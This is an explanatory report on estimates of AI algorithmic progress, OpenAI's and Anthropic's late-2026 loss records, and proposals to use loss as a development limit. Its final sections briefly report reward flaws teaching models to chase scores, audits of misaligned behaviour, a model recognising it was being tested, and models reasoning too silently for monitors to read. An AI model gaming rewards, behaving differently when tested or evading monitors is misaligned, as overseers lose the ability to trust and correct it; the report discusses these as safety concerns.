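They left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year. Shrinking profit margins could explain part of that, so they repeated the fit for open-weight models, whose prices should stay close to cost because any company can download and offer them. Those prices fell 4.6-fold a year. Hardware costs for a given performance were dropping by 30% a year, so they multiplied 4.6 by 0.7 and attributed the remaining 3.2-fold (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8) to better algorithms. Competition mathematics problems gave almost the same figure, 3.3.

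The result depends on studying only the best-value models. For all open-weight models, the GPQA figure after the hardware correction is 0.85, with an interval from 0.4 to 1.7, which gives no evidence of progress. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers design many models for other goals, such as speed. The rate also varies with the score. Before any corrections, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

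The price study measures the efficiency of running models, which can improve while training becomes less efficient. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that developers can make a model about ten times cheaper to run by using 10 to 100 times more compute to train it. Correcting for hardware and profit margins doesn't remove this effect. The paper still gives the price study half the weight in its average of four estimates, because its question is how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could run.

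### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | What is held fixed | Period | Yearly factor | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main estimate | capability, with $k$ from three model families | up to 2025 | 6× (1 to 50) | either way, from the value of $k$ |
| The same paper, direct check | capability band | up to 2025 | about 10× (2 to 400) | either way, from a few unusual models |
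| Gundlach and colleagues, prices | benchmark score, best-value open-weight models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 3.2× (1.5 to 6.8) | upward, if developers train longer to make models cheaper to run |
| Forum analysis | minimum score on a ten-benchmark index | March 2023 to September 2025 | 16× or 57× | upward, from training aimed at benchmarks and errors in compute |
| Forum essay | performance on practical tasks | about 2023 to 2025 | 4.5× | personal judgement |

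Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Analysts can directly observe catch-up progress, which is the decline in the compute needed to match an earlier result. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable models, and expressing it in compute requires a guess about how far older methods would have scaled. The forum analysis and the direct check both measure catch-up progress. The main Rosetta Stone estimate comes closer to measuring frontier progress, because it follows the most capable models and uses $k$ to calculate how much compute the older methods would have needed.

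Catch-up can be faster than frontier progress because followers know that a result is possible, and often roughly how the leader achieved it. But frontier progress can be faster if the learning curve of the old methods is flattening. The speed of catch-up also depends on the leader, and the critic in the forum discussion suggested separate figures for catching up with an inefficient model like Grok 3 and with the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

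Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, mostly helps developers catch up with existing models faster. Suppose a company spends 10^25 FLOP on a large model and uses its answers to train a small one with 10^23 FLOP. If the small model matches an older model that took 10^24 FLOP, the saving looks tenfold, although the small model couldn't exist without the large one. The Rosetta Stone team left distilled models out of their main estimate for this reason. The forum analysis included them, on the grounds that followers will always be able to learn from existing models. Both choices are reasonable for the different questions they address, but companies rarely disclose distillation, so nobody can exclude distilled models consistently. Including them lowered the Rosetta Stone estimate only slightly, from about sixfold to fivefold.

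Benchmark scores can also rise without a matching rise in general ability. Developers train newer models for the kinds of tasks that current benchmarks contain, and test questions leak into training data over time (contamination). The forum analysis acknowledges both limitations. To look for the first effect, the Rosetta Stone paper compared benchmarks that major developers report with ones that they don't. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, a difference that could easily be chance. With a $k$ of 0.168, however, 0.12 units is equivalent to doubling the training compute, so the test can't rule out a bias large enough to matter. Training that makes a model better at a task also isn't always an improvement in algorithms. The 2025 forum essay points out that paying people to build thousands of practice tasks for reinforcement learning is more like buying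 equipment than discovering a method.

The critic also counted reasoning as a source of bias, because it raises scores by using more compute per answer, which estimates based on training compute ignore. The author replied that reasoning is a better method, as the transformer was. Both have a point, but the extra compute matters to users who pay for the answers. In the price study, roughly half of the progress on GPQA Diamond coincided with higher spending per run, and the cost of running the best available model on the benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

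Errors in the data have the largest effect on the catch-up estimates. Outsiders must estimate most companies' training compute, and the method picks the model with the lowest figure at each threshold, so an underestimate is likely to set a record, while an overestimate usually drops out. If two records are seven months apart and the second model's compute is underestimated by half, the yearly factor is 3.3 times too high. Early versions of the forum analysis gave rates of about 200-fold because of a few wrong entries in the compute database. Capability scores are least certain for small, older models, which catch-up estimates often rely on. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* acknowledges patchier coverage of smaller models, and the index's 90% interval for Llama 3.1-8B is 104 to 121, compared with 144 to 147 for GPT-5 mini.

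Many proprietary models are missing because nobody has a good estimate of their compute. If OpenAI's o1 were included, it would have reached Grok 3's level first, perhaps with much less compute, and the later savings at that level would look smaller. Existing estimates for proprietary models may also be biased. Anthropic has since said that public estimates of its training compute are typically too high, which would exaggerate catch-up at scores one of its models reached first and understate it where one came later.

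## The loss records OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026

Analysts had been relying on benchmark scores partly because the leading developers kept their loss figures secret. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which Pachocki, its chief scientist, gave the log-perplexity of the company's base models (the raw predictors that pretraining produces) back to GPT-3.5. Anthropic published a similar record on 4 December. In both, loss fell faster in 2026 than in earlier years. But neither company published the compute behind each model, so the records plot loss against date rather than compute, and outsiders disagree about what caused the fall.

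### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI measured every model on the same held-out sample of its own code. The table takes its more precise values from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) and the rest from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts them to perplexities using natural logarithms, as Raschka (2026) does when explaining the measure in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

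| Model | Year | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| o1 | 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

The values are low because code is repetitive. By the end of the record, the typical uncertainty about the next token was close to that of a coin toss. For comparison, the NanoGPT speedrun, which trains a far smaller model on ordinary web text, has a target loss of 3.28.

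Loss changed little in the middle of the record. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 was barely better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. He concludes that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the stages after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

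Pachocki also links loss levels to abilities. According to overfeed.news's summary of the post, a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, though this is a guess. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

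### A break in February 2026

At METR, Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's losses by release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left out the unreleased November model. Its loss is lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's, so including it would probably have made the second line steeper.

The exact ratio doesn't deserve much weight. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR gets anything from four to ten, depending on how it fits the trend. The first line fits the early years poorly, because the biggest drop before 2026 came at the start, between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Starting at GPT-4 instead would make the line almost flat and the ratio much larger. The second line covers only about nine months. Still,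 the table shows without any fitting that loss fell much faster in 2026.

If the faster rate continued, OpenAI's unreleased model would be two and a half to four months away from the 0.68 to 0.70 range. At the old rate, it would be one and a half to two and a half years away.

### Why a power law predicts a slowdown

A straight line on such a plot is already more than a scaling law would lead one to expect. Suppose effective compute grows at a constant continuous rate $g$, and the reducible loss $R$ follows a power law with slope $b$. Then

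$$R(t) = R_0\,e^{-bgt}, \qquad \frac{dL}{dt} = -\,b\,g\,R(t)$$

Each year the loss falls by a fixed percentage of the remaining reducible loss, so the yearly drop keeps shrinking. If the slope is 0.15, effective compute grows tenfold a year and the reducible loss starts at 0.50, the loss would fall by 0.146, 0.103 and 0.073 in the first three years.

Turning the equation around gives the growth rate that a given fall requires:

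$$g = \frac{-\,dL/dt}{b\,R}$$

For the loss to fall seven times as fast on an unchanged curve, the growth rate of effective compute has to be at least seven times as high, and it has to keep rising as $R$ shrinks. Alternatively, a new architecture or better data might have made the curve steeper or lowered its floor, in which case we can infer little about the new models from the old slope.

### What the fall could be worth in compute

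Converting a drop of 0.156 into compute requires the slope and the irreducible loss for OpenAI's code. Neither is public, so the inputs here are only illustrative. With a slope of 0.15, which is close to the original Chinchilla value, the drop is equivalent to using 3.1 times the compute if the reducible loss starts at 1.0, and 12 times if it starts at 0.5. At that slope, the true multiple must be above 3.1, because OpenAI's total loss was only about 0.9 before the drop and the reducible loss can't exceed the total.

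| Reducible loss before the drop | Implied floor | Compute multiple, slope 0.15 | Compute multiple, slope 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 3.6× | 6.7× |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 5.4× | 12× |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 12× | 42× |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 130× | 1,500× |

The possible values differ by a factor of more than 100, even though everyone agrees on the loss. The first row is not a safe minimum, because fits without a floor tend to give shallower slopes. With the slope of 0.050 that OpenAI's researchers found in 2020, the figure in the first row would be 45-fold.

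By the same arithmetic, the fall of 0.022 a year in the slow years, with a slope of 0.15, corresponds to effective compute growing by a factor of only 1.2 a year if the reducible loss is 0.9, and 1.35 if it is 0.5. This is odd because the factor should cover both better methods and larger training runs, yet most published estimates put the growth from methods alone at threefold or more a year.

One way to reconcile these is that OpenAI's newer models weren't always bigger. A company that doubles its efficiency and halves the compute for its next base model will get the same loss and a much cheaper product. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. The flat stretch is therefore compatible with a lot of algorithmic progress, and part of the later fall may just reflect OpenAI's return to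 using efficiency gains to lower loss. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would largely settle the question.

### Delayed research and a jump in compute

The most ordinary explanation comes from a forum comment by gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research bearing fruit at the same time. March is close to the bend in METR's plot. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied all the ordinary improvements found in the meantime, and then scaled up quickly on hardware it already had. GPT-6.2 Astra came about five or six months after Spud, which was enough time for a very large run, since outsiders usually estimate that one takes three or four months. gw calls this explanation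 "the null hypothesis to beat" and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out.

Earlier forecasts had pointed to an increase in compute. The publication Transformer reported that Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to need more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, and noted that companies need time to build data centers. Another forum writer, Nesov, had predicted that OpenAI would have to keep the smaller GPT-5 as its flagship until mid to late 2026 because it didn't yet have enough of Nvidia's newer server racks to offer a large model to all its users.

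But compute alone doesn't explain the losses well. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's earlier attempt at a much larger model, and its loss was only 0.028 below GPT-4o's. If it used ten times GPT-4o's compute (an assumption, since OpenAI's figures aren't public), then getting from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra would take at least five more steps of that size, or 100,000 times the compute. No developer has increased the size of its training runs by nearly that much in two years. Either the methods of 2026 were substantially better, or GPT-4.5 was a badly executed run that improved less than a model of its scale could have. Both explanations are consistent with gw's account.

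### Did AI do the research?

A more consequential explanation is that AI systems sped up the research. If so, the improved systems that resulted could speed it up further, whereas a backlog of delayed research would eventually run out.

The timing is only suggestive. Pachocki wrote in the post that OpenAI "could conceivably see" an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, as soon as 2027. AI may have helped in 2026, but this wording suggests that the avalanche in pretraining had not yet begun.

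Another forum writer, nostalgebraist, questions whether coding agents explain the speed-up in Anthropic's capability scores (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread from 2024). OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people credit coding agents for the second speed-up, but nobody did for the first, when agents weren't yet good enough. Each company sped up once, by a similar factor, and the industry as a whole did not speed up fourfold. So nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speed-up couldn't simply have come from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did.

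This is a good argument about index scores, and it removes one piece of evidence for AI-assisted research. But it can't explain the 2026 fall in OpenAI's loss record, because OpenAI measured its models before reinforcement learning.

If OpenAI was catching up on a backlog, its loss should soon flatten again, at least until the next large increase in compute, whereas it should keep falling if AI is doing a growing share of the work. The unreleased model's 0.732 doesn't help decide between these explanations, since gw's account already includes several scale-ups in quick succession.

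### Could the measurement be at fault?

OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for it. The change came nearly two years before the bend, so it can't have caused the 2026 fall, but it could have exaggerated the contrast. If the new tokens were 5% longer on this code, a model that predicted the text equally well would have an average loss per token about 5% higher. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then correspond to about 0.86 in the old tokens, and the loss would have fallen more before the bend than the published figures show. Spreading that correction over the years before the bend would reduce METR's ratio from seven to between four and five. Only another tokenizer change, to shorter tokens, could produce a false drop in 2026.

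Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the whole shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI admits that it has only a small amount of held-out data. Chance still seems unlikely to explain the shape, because all the models predict the same text. An unusually hard or easy passage affects all of them, so most of that error cancels when one compares two models.

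A more serious possibility is that the test favors newer models. It consists of code, and developers have been working hard on coding agents. Raschka gives the proportion of code in the training mix as an example of the dull work that improves pretraining. More code in the mix would lower the loss on OpenAI's repository more than it would lower the loss on novels or legal documents. Earlier OpenAI models might also have written some of the held-out code, which would presumably be easy for their successors to predict. In either case, the fall in loss would be real for this text but would overstate general progress. OpenAI could check by publishing losses for several kinds of text, per character instead of per token.

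### Anthropic's loss curve

A second company's record helps here, because a quirk of OpenAI's test set wouldn't affect it. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling-law study, published his company's curve in reply to Pachocki. These are the values in 机器之心's account:

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
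| Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet (three models) | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, has a loss of 0.237. The internal model from November is the strongest the company uses itself.

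Anthropic's loss of 0.225 isn't comparable with OpenAI's 0.732, because the two companies measured different text and loss per token also depends on the tokenizer. Their yearly falls aren't comparable either. Neither company has published the floor below which its loss can't fall, so a drop of 0.01 could be a small or a large part of the reducible loss.

The shape of each curve is more informative. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the November model. Its rate of improvement thus doubled, while OpenAI's rose by a factor of seven. Even the doubling is doubtful, because it depends on the choice of endpoints and mixes release dates with the dates of internal models, which appear on the plot before any release. Between April's Mythos Preview and September's Opus 5.5, both released models, the loss fell by 0.017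 a year, which shows no acceleration.

METR updated its analysis after Anthropic's post and, according to Techkoll, found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. The change is less clear than OpenAI's, perhaps because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. This favours gw's reading. If AI assistance were the main cause, both companies should show a similar bend, since both have strong coding agents, whereas a backlog of delayed pretraining work would be specific to OpenAI.

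### Below 10^26 FLOP

Kaplan also wrote in his post that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, added on social media that many took far less and that people tend to overestimate the figure. Kaplan attributes this to algorithmic progress, which he says has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it put no limit on the speed of its research.

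The claim is quite different from the finding of Ho and colleagues, who attributed 60–95% of the gains in language modelling up to 2023 to scale. Both could be right about their own periods. Kaplan is in a much better position to know, since he can see the compute for every Claude model. Readers can't see those figures, and "under 10^26" is only an upper bound, so nobody outside Anthropic can convert the published curve into a compute-equivalent gain.

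The 10^26 figure covers a single run and leaves out the compute used for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research because all three use a great deal of it. The figure also excludes the compute that went into any larger model that wrote some of the run's training text. This is the same distillation problem that affects catch-up estimates.

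California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define frontier models using a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If the leading Claude models are below that threshold, the state laws may not cover some of the systems they were written for. Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June 2026. Its disclosure also weakens the case for capping the size of training runs. Forethought had argued that such a cap could work well if most efficiency gains come from scaling up, but several generations of better models below 10^26 FLOP suggest that developers can improve models considerably without larger runs.

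### Equal loss, unequal ability

Both posts treat loss as a useful sign of what a model will be able to do. How good a sign it is can be checked against Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. (Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models as the public gets them, so comparisons between the companies favour Claude.)

| Model | Loss on own company's text | Index score |
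|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's November model | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Loss is therefore nearly useless for ranking OpenAI's models from 2024 and 2025. It ranks models better over longer periods, and the models with the lowest loss at each company are also the most capable in the table. But those models also had more reinforcement learning, so the table can't show how much of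 their improvement came from pretraining.

Conversely, OpenAI's loss fell steeply in 2026, but METR found no matching bend in the Epoch index or its own index. Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested a reason on 5 December. As Techkoll describes it, a model's score depends on how well its base model predicts and on how effectively it uses a long output, such as a chain of reasoning. Models can write as much as they need when they are scored for the indexes. Under this explanation, OpenAI's models improved mainly at using long outputs in 2024 and 2025, which leaves the base model's loss unchanged. In 2026 the base models improved instead, and the scores kept rising at about the same pace.

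This hypothesis fits the numbers well. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss, and from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra it rose by 27 points while loss fell by 0.141. But the hypothesis appears in a short research note, which METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports, and two separate causes can be made to fit almost any pair of curves. The causes will be hard to separate because, as Epoch AI observes, longer outputs, more compute per answer and heavier reinforcement learning all arrived within a few months of one another.

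### Loss as a limit on development

Pachocki published the data to support his proposal that each developer adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss suits this purpose because it sums up a broad range of abilities in one number and doesn't saturate the way benchmarks do. Developers can also measure it before they begin reinforcement learning, which is the riskier part of training. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes considers loss a much better basis for limits than compute, because so much of the recent progress has come from efficiency.

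Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but sees problems with using it as a limit. Loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit between 0.88 and 0.90 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Loss is also easy to manipulate. 机器之心 lists some of Kaplan's examples, including changing how the learning rate falls at the end of a run and adding a secondary training objective. These changes can make the loss look worse without harming the finished product, and customers don't pay for a low loss. Lowering an index score is harder because the developer has to either sell a worse model or lie about it.

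Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers toward small base models with very heavy reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. A flaw in the reward for one of thousands of practice tasks can teach a model to pursue high scores. Anthropic ran automated audits of four models that went through later training together and found the least misaligned behaviour in the most capable, Fable 5.2, which scored 2.67 compared with 3.19 for Haiku 5.5. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, and it is weak evidence because Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising that it was being tested.

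OpenAI has the opposite worry, because it has found that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitors to improve along with the models. He would keep loss as an early warning and add capability indexes, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research. He would also have independent evaluators inside the companies test models before release.

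Developers could also keep improving their methods while they wait at a limit, as Lorica notes in summarising Anthropic's case. When the limit rose, they could apply all those improvements at once. If gw is right about 2026, the loss in OpenAI's record fell sharply after such a wait.
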